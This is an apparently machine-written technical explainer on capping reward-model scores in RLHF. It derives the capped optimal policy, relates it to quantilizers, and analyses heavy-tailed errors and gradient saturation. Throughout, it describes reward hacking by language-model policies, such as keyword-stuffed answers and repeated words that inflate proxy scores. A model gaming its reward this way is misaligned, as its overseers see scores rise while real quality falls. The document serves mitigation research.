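# Capping Reward Model Scores: Saturation at the Ceiling and Its Effect on Reward Hacking

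## Reward models, reward hacking and where the cap is applied

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shapes how a language model answers once it can produce fluent text. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices, then train the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is only an estimate of quality. Under long training, the language model drifts towards answers that the reward model scores too highly, so scores climb while quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this reward hacking. One of the simplest countermeasures is to cap the score. The developer picks a ceiling c, and training treats every score above c as c.

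Many training runs no longer use a reward model of this kind. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe verifiable rewards, such as answer checks in mathematics and unit tests in code, as the current standard, and note that they allow much longer training. Reward models built from preferences remain useful for open-ended work such as counselling and fiction, where no program can check an answer, but reward hacking is still a problem there.

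### The training loop

The language model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution π(y | x) over answers y to a prompt x. A frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model π_ref, stays in memory for comparison. One round of training runs as follows.

1. The policy samples an answer y to a prompt x.
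2. The reward model takes in the prompt and the answer and outputs a single number r(x, y), the proxy score.
3. The training program subtracts a KL penalty. It takes the probability that the policy gave to the answer, divides it by the probability that the reference model gives to the same answer, takes the logarithm, and multiplies by a weight β.
4. The program compares the result with a baseline. The difference is the advantage: positive if the answer did better than expected, negative if it did worse.
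5. The program updates the policy's weights, so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Averaged over many answers, the log-ratio in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training as a whole therefore tries to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

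The penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text it started with. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that it doesn't correct the reward model's errors, and that it also restrains the policy when a large change would be an improvement.

Algorithms differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. When developers apply PPO to language models, they train the policy alongside a critic, usually a network of similar size, that predicts the reward still to come at each point in the answer. This prediction is the baseline, and the advantage reflects how far the actual reward exceeds it.

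Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *DeepSeekMath*, does not use a critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in the paper's runs), subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then raises or lowers an answer's probability according to how its reward compares with the others in its group.

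### Scores with no zero and no maximum

The number in step 2 looks like a mark out of something, and it isn't. Most reward models of this type rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into strengths. If people preferred answer y⁺ to answer y⁻, the model puts the probability of that preference at

P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of 1 between the scores corresponds to a probability of about 73 percent, a gap of 3 to about 95 percent and a gap of 6 to about 99.8 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed preferences as probable as possible.

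The formula for training the reward model uses only the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues note that adding a constant C(x) to the scores of all answers to a prompt, with a different constant for each prompt, therefore leaves the fit to the data unchanged, so the scale has no fixed zero. Plain GRPO removes the constant by subtracting the group mean, but the constant affects which scores a cap changes. For example, if a reward model scores three answers to one prompt 2, 3 and 4, and three equally good answers to another prompt 6, 7 and 8, a ceiling of 5 leaves the first prompt's scores unchanged and turns the second's into 5, 5 and 5.

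In practice, the per-prompt offsets carry some information about quality, though Bradley–Terry training doesn't guarantee it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, took six open reward models and subtracted from each score the average score of other answers to the same prompt. They then selected the top 30 percent of a pool of answers to many different prompts. For all six models, the answers selected by adjusted score were less helpful than those selected by raw score, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Eisenstein and colleagues make the offsets less arbitrary by adding a small term to the reward model's training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

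Reward model scores have no natural maximum either. Widening the gap between a preferred answer and a rejected one always improves the fit a little, and no finite gap makes the fit perfect. In ordinary Bradley–Terry scoring, where each competitor has its own number, a competitor that has won at least once and never lost has an infinite best-fitting strength (*Neural Bradley-Terry Rating*, 2023). A neural network that shares its weights across all answers and is trained for a limited time will give finite scores. But no particular score means "as good as an answer can be", and the policy can always gain by finding an answer that scores higher.

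### Where the reward model goes wrong

An open-ended reward scale can do damage because the reward model's high scores can be wrong. The model's errors concentrate on answers unlike those it learned from, and training the policy moves it towards such answers.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured this by training 25 reward models for each task and model size, all on the same data and differing only in random seeds. The models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons similar to the training data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones agreed with human choices 71.4 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when asked to pick the best of 16 candidate answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. The disagreement grew further when a policy was trained against one of the models, which means the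 high scores increasingly reflected that model's quirks.

Some reward model errors are crude. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to find bad answers that score well, and found that leading reward models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. Human raters had seen few such answers, so the reward models had little training data on them.

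Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, reserve the term "reward hacking" for cases where optimisation shifts probability towards answers that raise the proxy score while lowering true quality. Under this definition, a wrong score on an answer that the policy never produces is just an error, which becomes a hack when training makes the answer common.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a PPO run without a cap, with the small open model Gemma2-2B as the policy. The user asks for an introduction slide, an overview slide and other content for a presentation on VLSI (very-large-scale integration, or putting huge numbers of transistors on one chip) in aerospace and defence. The policy's answer begins "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads" and goes on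 to aeronautical nebulae and celestial gardens. It mentions silicon and aeronautics but is otherwise close to meaningless, and its opening contains nothing usable on a slide. Fu and colleagues interpret this as keyword stuffing, in which the policy strings together words that tend to raise the score, whether or not they make sense.

Some reward hacks are visible only across many answers. Baldo and colleagues trained a policy to write short stories against a reward model fitted to human preferences. The policy's score on an outside creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8 by the end of training, while its score from the reward model kept rising. By then, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In their counselling experiment, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 percent. A rater who saw only one of these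 replies would have had no reason to object to the opening, which is harmless on its own.

### The cap and the KL penalty

The one-sided cap replaces the proxy score with

min(r(x, y), c).

Fu and colleagues tested a cap of c = 5.0. An answer that scores 4 keeps its 4, and answers that score 6 or 60 both count as 5. The argument for capping is that the highest scores are the least reliable. In the same experiments, they converted scores into the reward model's implied probability that the policy's answer beats one from the reference model. That probability tracked an independent judge's verdicts fairly well at first, but less well once it passed about 0.8.

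Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, use a two-sided version, which also puts a floor under very low scores, and they write out the full reward:

clip(r(x, y), −c, c) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

Here clip(r, −c, c) means r itself if it lies between −c and c, and otherwise the nearer of the two limits. The clip applies only to the proxy score, and the full KL penalty is subtracted afterwards. The pseudocode of Fu and colleagues follows the same order for PPO: the program scores the answer, reshapes the score, applies the KL penalty to each token, and adds the reshaped score at the last token. *DeepSeekMath*'s form of GRPO separates the two further by putting the KL term directly in the training loss, after the program has computed the advantages, instead of in the reward.

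The order matters, as some made-up numbers show. Take an ordinary good answer and an outlier, with a ceiling of 5.

| | Ordinary answer | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy score r | 6 | 12 |
| KL penalty | 1 | 4 |
| No cap: r − penalty | 5 | 8 |
| Cap on the score: min(r, 5) − penalty | 4 | 1 |
| Cap on the total: min(r − penalty, 5) | 5 | 5 |

Without a cap, the outlier gets the higher total reward. With the cap on the reward model's score, both answers score 5, but the outlier has a larger penalty for its distance from the reference model, so the ordinary answer gets the higher total. If the cap were applied to the total instead, the two answers would tie, and the distance penalty would have no effect in this case.

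### Other things called clipping

PPO has its own clip, which applies to changes in token probabilities rather than to reward scores. After sampling a batch of answers, PPO typically makes several updates on it. For each token, it computes the ratio of the current policy's probability to the probability at the time of sampling, and clips this ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2. At this setting, once a token from a good answer has become 20 percent more likely, that sample no longer pushes the token's probability up.

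Ratio clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch, but it doesn't change the reward. The ratio starts again from 1 on the next batch, and an outlier with a score of 12 would still get a higher reward than an answer with a score of 6. Over thousands of batches, the policy can therefore move a long way towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Smaller steps may still help. Chen and colleagues found that, with the reward cap switched off, a tighter ε improved their policies' results against a judge by around 2.5 points at comparable answer lengths. A developer can use either ratio clipping or the reward cap without the other.

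The term "clipping" is used for other quantities too. The PPO code of Fu and colleagues also clips the critic's loss and the size of the gradients, and *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) analyses what happens when developers clip the KL term itself. Readers therefore learn little from a report that a run used "clipping" unless they know which quantity was clipped.

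Reward clipping goes back to video games. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained agents on seven games with very different scoring scales. They set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 so that the same learning rate would work for all the games, but this meant an agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one.

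In RLHF, the motive for capping rewards has shifted from equalizing scales to distrust of high scores, but capping still discards differences between rewards. A ceiling at 5 removes the extra reward for going from 5 to 12, whether the higher score comes from a string of keywords or from a much better answer. It also leaves the reward for an exploit that scores 4.9 unchanged. For any cap, hard or smooth, we still need to ask whether it stops the policy from optimizing for outlier scores and how much it reduces what the policy would otherwise learn.

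## How a cap changes the policy that training aims for

With a KL penalty, the objective has a single best policy, and its formula follows from a short calculation. Substituting the capped score into that formula shows how the cap changes the policy.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt and drop it from the notation. Written out as sums, the training objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

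where the sums run over all possible answers y.

1. Since r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), the score can move inside the logarithm: J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].
2. The terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1. Call their sum Z and divide each of them by it. The result is a proper probability distribution, π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
3. In terms of π*, the objective becomes J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

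Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves the result this way. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with Lagrange multipliers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

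The formula is easiest to use as a statement about odds. For two answers a and b,

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β).

The policy's odds of giving one response rather than another are the reference model's odds multiplied by the exponential of the score gap divided by β. A gap of one point multiplies the odds by 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Because of this exponential, errors among the highest scores do the most harm. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated the optimal policy's win rate when a reward model ranks the best answers in reverse order and all others correctly. The win rate is acceptable while the policy stays close to the reference model, then collapses as the policy moves away. In the opposite case, where the reward model ranks only the top 10 percent correctly and misgrades the rest, the win rate quickly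 approaches the best achievable win rate at moderate KL divergence.

With a cap, the best policy becomes

π_c(y) = π_ref(y) exp(min(r(y), c)/β) / Z_c,

where Z_c is the new sum. If two answers both score above c, the gap between their capped scores is zero, the exponential equals 1, and their odds are what they were under the reference model. Suppose the reference model writes answer a a thousand times as often as answer b. The capped optimum does the same, whether b scores 6 or 60. Above the ceiling, the reference model's preferences replace the reward model's ranking.

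If the reference model gives much more probability to one of the tied answers than to the others, so does the optimum, rather than spreading probability evenly over them. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes the related point that when the KL penalty is weak and all correct answers get equal rewards, the target distribution itself tends to concentrate.

### Three answers and two ceilings

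Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The reference model gives an ordinary answer 90 percent of the time, a good one 9.99 percent of the time, and an exploit, which the reward model badly overrates, 0.01 percent of the time. Their scores are 1, 4 and 12. At β = 1, each answer's weight is its reference probability times the exponential of its score, and its share of the target policy is its weight divided by the total.

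| | Reference probability | Score | Weight, no cap | Share, no cap | Weight, c = 5 | Share, c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 1 | 2.45 | 10% | 2.45 | 31% |
| Good | 0.0999 | 4 | 5.45 | 23% | 5.45 | 69% |
| Exploit | 0.0001 | 12 | 16.28 | 67% | 0.015 | 0.2% |

Without a cap, the policy that training aims for gives the exploit two times out of three. A ceiling of 5 cuts the exploit to about 0.2 percent of responses, and the good answer becomes the most common response. At this β the cap works well, even though it is one point above the best honest score.

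A developer who wants more than 69 percent good answers might weaken the penalty. The share of answers that use the exploit then depends on exactly where the ceiling is.

| β | Exploit, no cap | Exploit, c = 5 | Exploit, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | nearly 100% | 13% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | 96% | 0.1% |

With c = 5, the exploit still scores one point more than the good answer. Under the reference model, the good answer is 999 times as likely as the exploit, so the exploit becomes more likely than the good answer once exp(1/β) exceeds 999, which happens when the penalty weight β falls below about 0.145. Without the cap, the gap is eight points, and the exploit becomes more likely at any β below about 1.16. The cap therefore lets the developer make the penalty up to eight times weaker before the exploit becomes the more likely answer.

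With c = 4, the good answer and the exploit both score at the ceiling, so the odds between them stay at the reference model's 999 to 1 at every β. Weakening the penalty by lowering β only moves probability from the ordinary answer to these two. At β = 0.1, the good answer has 99.9 percent of the probability and the exploit has 0.1 percent.

The ceiling must therefore be no higher than the scores sound answers can reach. If it is higher, only the exploit gets the top score, and the policy will favor the exploit when the penalty is weak enough. A ceiling below 4 would also limit the exploit's probability, but it would push the policy less strongly towards the good answer, whose probability is only 23 percent when c = 2 and β = 1. Reward model scores have per-prompt offsets, so sound answers may be able to reach a fixed ceiling on one prompt but not on another.

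### A bound on how much any answer can gain

The c = 4 column is an example of a general limit. Let q be the probability that an answer sampled from the reference model scores at or above the ceiling c. The capped optimum never makes an answer more than 1/q times as likely as the reference model does.

The proof compares the top and bottom of the formula for π_c. No capped score exceeds c, so the numerator for an answer y is at most π_ref(y) exp(c/β). The denominator Z_c adds up the weights of all answers. Those at the ceiling alone contribute q · exp(c/β), so Z_c is at least that large. Dividing one by the other gives

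π_c(y) ≤ π_ref(y) / q.

Summing over any set of answers S gives π_c(S) ≤ π_ref(S) / q. This bound doesn't depend on β, so it holds however weak the penalty is, as long as it isn't zero. Since no answer's probability grows by more than a factor of 1/q, the KL divergence from the reference model can't exceed log(1/q).

In the example with c = 4, the good answer and the exploit both reach the ceiling, so q = 0.1. No answer can become more than ten times as likely, so an exploit that starts at 0.01 percent can't exceed 0.1 percent. A high ceiling fails to limit the exploit because good answers don't reach it and no longer contribute to q. With c = 5, only the exploit reaches the ceiling, so q = 0.0001. The bound then permits a 10,000-fold increase, and the exploit's probability could rise to 100 percent.

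The bound holds without anyone having to list the possible exploits. If the reference model produces a text that the reward model overrates once in a million samples, and q is 0.1, the optimal policy produces that text at most once in 100,000 samples. The bound also limits brilliant answers in the same way, and it gives little protection against exploits that the reference model already produces often.

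### Very small penalties and quantilizers

As β shrinks towards zero, the capped optimum settles into a simple form. Divide the top and bottom of the formula by exp(c/β). Each answer at the ceiling then keeps its reference probability as its weight. An answer that falls short by a gap g has its weight multiplied by exp(−g/β), which goes to zero. What remains is

π_c(y) → π_ref(y) / q if r(y) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise.

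This limit is the reference model conditioned on reaching the ceiling. One could sample from it by drawing answers from the reference model and discarding those that score below c. Dymetman derives the same limit for any reward that attains its upper bound, and calculates that the KL divergence tends to log(1/q). Of all policies that always score the maximum, this one is closest to the reference model.

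How quickly the policy reaches the ceiling depends on q as well as β. Dymetman gives a formula for rewards with two levels, which fits the three-answer example at c = 4, where the capped scores are 1 and 4. For 90 percent of answers to reach the ceiling in that example, β must be about 0.68. If the reference model already reached the ceiling half the time, a β of about 1.37 would be enough. The same β can therefore constrain the policy loosely on one prompt and tightly on another.

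Some recent work on reasoning models drops the KL penalty, setting β to exactly zero. A capped objective then has no single best policy. Any policy that gives only answers at the ceiling achieves the maximum, including one that gives the exploit every time. In theory, a cap therefore needs some penalty, however small, to break the tie.

The conditioned reference model closely resembles the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced in a 2016 paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a human might plausibly take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the base probabilities, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10 percent. Taylor worried about agents that pursue an incomplete goal to extremes.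 For example, an agent told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash in the process.

Taylor proved the same kind of bound for harm that the utility function misses. If that harm is never negative, the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of sampling from the base distribution, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most 100 times. A q-quantilizer also gets the most expected utility of any policy that makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, because it gives the top actions exactly 1/q times their base probability and the others none.

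A reward cap fixes the score threshold, so q varies from prompt to prompt, whereas a quantilizer keeps q fixed and lets the threshold vary. If one reference answer in five reaches the ceiling, the cap allows at most a fivefold gain, but if only one in 100,000 does, the limit is 100,000-fold. When β isn't close to zero, the capped optimum also keeps some answers that score below the ceiling, which a quantilizer wouldn't.

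Taylor's guarantee has known weaknesses, and the capped policy shares at least one of them, the poor behaviour in repeated games mentioned in MIRI's summary. Over three separate choices at q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution, so harm that arises only from the combination can grow by the same factor. When the reward model scores each reply in a conversation separately, the 1/q bound also applies to each reply and compounds over the conversation.

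Quantilization may also offer less than it seems to. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer becomes more powerful than its base model only to the extent that it becomes more dangerous. The bound reflects this trade-off, since a small q allows the same large increase in probability for exploits as for excellent answers.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three control tasks with flawed proxy rewards. In one task, a simulated hopper earned proxy reward for leaning forward, while its true score depended on staying up and moving ahead. Agents trained to maximise the proxy gamed it in all three tasks, and quantilizers earned more true reward than they did. But only the strictest quantilizer on the hopper task, which imitated the top 1 percent of human demonstrations, did substantially better than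 plain imitation of the demonstrations. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation, so limiting an exploit's share of a policy's behaviour doesn't by itself make the policy better than the one it started from.

Carey also shows that the guarantee holds when there is a limit to how far the proxy underrates actions. Without such a limit, the base distribution's results could depend on a few actions whose value the proxy doesn't capture at all, and a quantilizer might drop those actions. In that case, only imitation has any guarantee.

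### Heavy-tailed errors

The formula for the uncapped optimum assumes that the sum Z is finite. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens when it isn't. They treat the proxy score as true quality plus an error, and ask how often very large errors occur. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with positive a. If scores under the reference model have such a tail, Z is infinite for every β, so the objective has no maximum however strong the penalty is.

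The problem is policies that behave almost exactly like the reference model but in rare cases produce an answer with an enormous score. Suppose the reference model exceeds a score t with probability t^(−3).

- A policy could raise the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred. This adds at least 10 points to its average score, and its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.15.
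- It could aim for scores above a million instead. One such answer in 100,000 is now enough for the same gain, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003.

With a heavy tail, the policy can gain 10 points with almost no divergence by aiming for higher scores on fewer outputs. With a thinner tail, such as e^(−t), the same gain requires a divergence of about 10 whether the policy aims for higher scores on fewer outputs or lower scores on more, because higher scores become rare as fast as they become valuable.

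Such a policy may be no better than the reference model, because it gives much the same answers nearly all the time and its rare high scores come from error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A cap rules this out, because one answer in 100,000 can't raise the average by 10 points if no answer counts for more than 5. The sum Z_c is at most exp(c/β), so a best policy exists for every positive β, and the 1/q bound applies to it. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents the failure.

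Their other results show that a capped reward can still fail to improve quality if the cap is too high. They consider a policy that selects only answers scoring above a threshold t, which is what the capped optimum becomes when c = t and the penalty is very weak. Suppose errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently thinner tail. Then, as t rises, the average quality of the selected answers falls back to the reference model's average, because most answers that pass a very high threshold do so through a large error and are otherwise ordinary.

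Thin-tailed errors help only under further conditions. If quality has no upper limit, and errors are independent of quality and have a thin enough tail, the average quality of the selected answers rises without limit as the threshold rises. But Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which errors depend on quality. Quality follows a bell curve, and the reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes wide, bell-shaped errors on middling ones. Although the errors average zero at every level of quality, an extremely high score is more likely to come from a middling answer with a large positive error than from an excellent answer, and the average quality of the selected answers returns to zero, the overall mean, as the threshold rises.

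It isn't clear that real reward models have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones. The larger, with 7 billion parameters, scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal, which means a thin tail. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that gave the best one they found 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 and gain less than 0.03 points on average. They couldn't search all possible sequences, and later reward models may differ. Ordinary reward hacking doesn't need a heavy tail, since the exploit in the three-answer example scores only 12 and still comes to dominate the policy's answers.

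Bounding the reward also hides differences between large values that are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account if its reward is clipped. An alternative is to change the penalty and leave the scores uncapped. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, a related measure that increases more when a rare answer becomes much more common. For a broad class of heavy tails, a fixed limit on this divergence also limits how far the proxy score can rise.

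### Why training may miss the optimum

The formulas describe the best policy among all possible distributions over answers. Training adjusts a particular neural network in small steps and can produce a different policy. Dymetman shows this with a model small enough to calculate exactly. The model generates sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence earns a reward of 1 if its first and last tokens match, and 0 otherwise. The reference model produces a match about 35 percent of the time. The trained policy is limited because it chooses the last token based only on the middle one.

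Nine sequences earn the full reward. The reference model conditioned on success gives about 49 percent of its probability to the six whose middle token differs from the other two. At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97 percent on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it put 97 percent on one of those three. Both results exceed the 1/q bound, which would limit the three sequences to about 51 percent together. Training used the KL penalty throughout, but this policy couldn't represent the spread-out optimum, and concentrating on one sequence was an easy way to earn nearly full reward.

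Using a policy that could represent the optimum didn't fully prevent collapse. When β was small, gradient ascent from the reference model still collapsed because the early push towards reward concentrated the policy on a few sequences before the penalty could spread it out. Starting from a policy already trained with a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially.

Other theoretical papers reach similar conclusions. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the expected-reward objective itself pushes the policy to collapse, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) finds that in some cases under REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, a penalty weak enough to allow large improvements pulls the policy back strongly only after the probability of the best answers has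 fallen exponentially.

Under a capped reward, answers tied at the ceiling don't necessarily keep, during training, the relative odds that the reference policy gave them. If the policy concentrates on a few of these answers, the capped score doesn't favor the good ones over the exploits. The score also provides less training signal as more of the policy's sampled answers reach the ceiling.

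## Why the learning signal fades when most answers reach the ceiling

As the policy improves, more of its answers score above the ceiling and receive the same capped reward. Training works by comparing rewards, so the learning signal weakens.

### The policy gradient is a covariance

Let R(y) be the reward for answer y. The gradient of the average reward with respect to the policy's weights is

∇E[R(y)] = E[R(y) · s(y)], where s(y) = ∇ log π(y).

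The vector s(y) points in the direction in which the weights would have to move to make y more likely. Statisticians call it the score function, which has nothing to do with the reward model's score. Averaged over the policy's own answers, these directions cancel. Probabilities always sum to 1, so

E[s(y)] = Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

Subtracting E[R] · E[s] from the gradient therefore changes nothing, and what results is the definition of a covariance. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write it as

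∇E[R(y)] = Cov(R(y), s(y)).

If every answer earns the same reward, whether 5 or 500, the covariance is zero and so is the expected gradient. When rewards vary, the gradient's length is at most their standard deviation times the typical length of s(y). A cap can reduce that standard deviation but never increase it, because capping never widens the gap between two scores.

Suppose an answer reaches the ceiling with probability p and otherwise falls short by g, and training adjusts only the log-odds of reaching it. The score function is then 1 − p for an answer at the ceiling and −p for one below it. Its covariance with the reward, which is the expected gradient, is g · p(1 − p). As p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the expected gradient falls from 0.25g to about 0.01g.

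### Eight answers under three ceilings

Suppose a policy gives eight answers to one prompt, and the reward model scores them 4.2, 4.6, 5.1, 5.5, 5.8, 6.3, 6.9 and 12. GRPO standardises the scores into these advantages.

| Proxy score | No cap | c = 5 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | −0.91 | −2.33 | 0 |
| 4.6 | −0.74 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 5.1 | −0.52 | +0.54 | 0 |
| 5.5 | −0.35 | +0.54 | 0 |
| 5.8 | −0.22 | +0.54 | 0 |
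| 6.3 | 0.00 | +0.54 | 0 |
| 6.9 | +0.26 | +0.54 | 0 |
| 12 | +2.47 | +0.54 | 0 |

Without a cap, the outlier raises the group's mean to 6.3 and receives about 90 percent of the positive advantage. The answer at 5.8 scores higher than four of the other seven, but training makes it less likely because its score is below the mean.

With c = 5, six answers tie at an advantage of +0.54. The outlier is one of them, so training still raises its probability, but no more strongly than it does for the answer that scored 5.1. Most of the remaining information is about the two weakest answers, and the one that scored 4.2 has the largest advantage in magnitude, at −2.33. With c = 4, all eight answers tie, so their advantages are zero and the reward has no effect on the update.

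Dividing by the standard deviation hides how much the cap has compressed the scores. The standard deviation falls from 2.30 without a cap to 0.28 with c = 5. Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but skips the division, would give the six tied answers an advantage of only +0.15 and the weakest answer an advantage of −0.65.

### How often a whole group ties

If each answer reaches the ceiling independently with probability p, all eight do so with probability p⁸. The table below also covers groups of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* uses. It gives the average push in the one-number policy above, with and without GRPO's division.

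| Chance of reaching the ceiling | Full tie, group of 8 | Full tie, group of 64 | Average push without division | Average push with GRPO, group of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | practically 0 | 0.25g | 0.46 |
| 90% | 43% | 0.1% | 0.09g | 0.21 |
| 99% | 92% | 53% | 0.01g | 0.026 |

The division cancels the gap g and scales up small differences, but it can't produce a signal when all the answers in a group tie, which soon happens in most small groups. As the share of answers at the ceiling rises from 50 to 99 percent, the average push falls about 25-fold without the division and about 18-fold with it. Larger groups tie less often, but the developer has to pay for the extra answers.

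The average p over a whole training set understates the problem because the policy reaches the ceiling more often on some prompts than on others. If it always reaches the ceiling on half the prompts and 80 percent of the time on the rest, the average is 90 percent, but 58 percent of groups tie, compared with 43 percent if every prompt had the same 90 percent rate. Such unevenness is likely under a fixed ceiling because reward model scores are offset by different amounts for different prompts.

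In GRPO runs with right-or-wrong rewards, all the answers in a group often get the same reward. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on medium-difficulty math problems, using groups of eight answers. Between 28 and 45 percent of groups had identical rewards. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, 24.8 percent of groups were entirely wrong and 15.2 percent were entirely correct, and only the entirely correct groups resemble saturation at a ceiling.

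Across 245 configurations, He and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.785 between the share of tied groups in the first 100 steps and final accuracy. The configurations differed in model size and problem difficulty, which affect accuracy in other ways, so the correlation doesn't measure how much the ties themselves lowered accuracy.

Ties also become more common as training succeeds. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) plots the mean and spread of rewards in each group for agents that operate phone apps. The groups varied widely before training. Afterwards, groups with almost no spread dominated, and they were most concentrated near the maximum mean reward.

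### Low variance and slow learning

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved an explicit limit on the gradient for a single prompt. For rewards between −1 and 1, its length is at most

6 · L · γ · SD^(2/3),

where L is the length of the answer in tokens, γ measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights, and SD is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's answers. An eightfold drop in SD lowers the limit fourfold. The average reward doesn't appear in the formula, so the gradient can vanish when the policy is far from the best reward. The authors prove that the same happens under PPO. Optimisers such as Adam don't solve the problem, because they rescale the gradient of a whole batch, and a prompt with little spread still contributes little compared with the others.

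To see whether this matters in practice, they used PPO to train two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on seven text-generation datasets from the GRUE benchmark. Three datasets contained many prompts for which nearly all of the pretrained model's answers earned about the same low reward. PPO changed rewards the least on such prompts. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward spread and the change in its average reward was 0.48 under PPO and 0.05 under supervised training on reference answers.

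Poor exploration could also explain this, since a model that never samples a good answer can't learn from it. Razin and colleagues therefore built classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could calculate the exact gradient. They pretrained each model to spread its probability over several labels per example, then rewarded one label with 1 and all others with −1. For some examples, the rewarded label was not among the pretrained ones, so almost every likely output earned −1. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum. The same happened in a version where the initial reward was fairly high.

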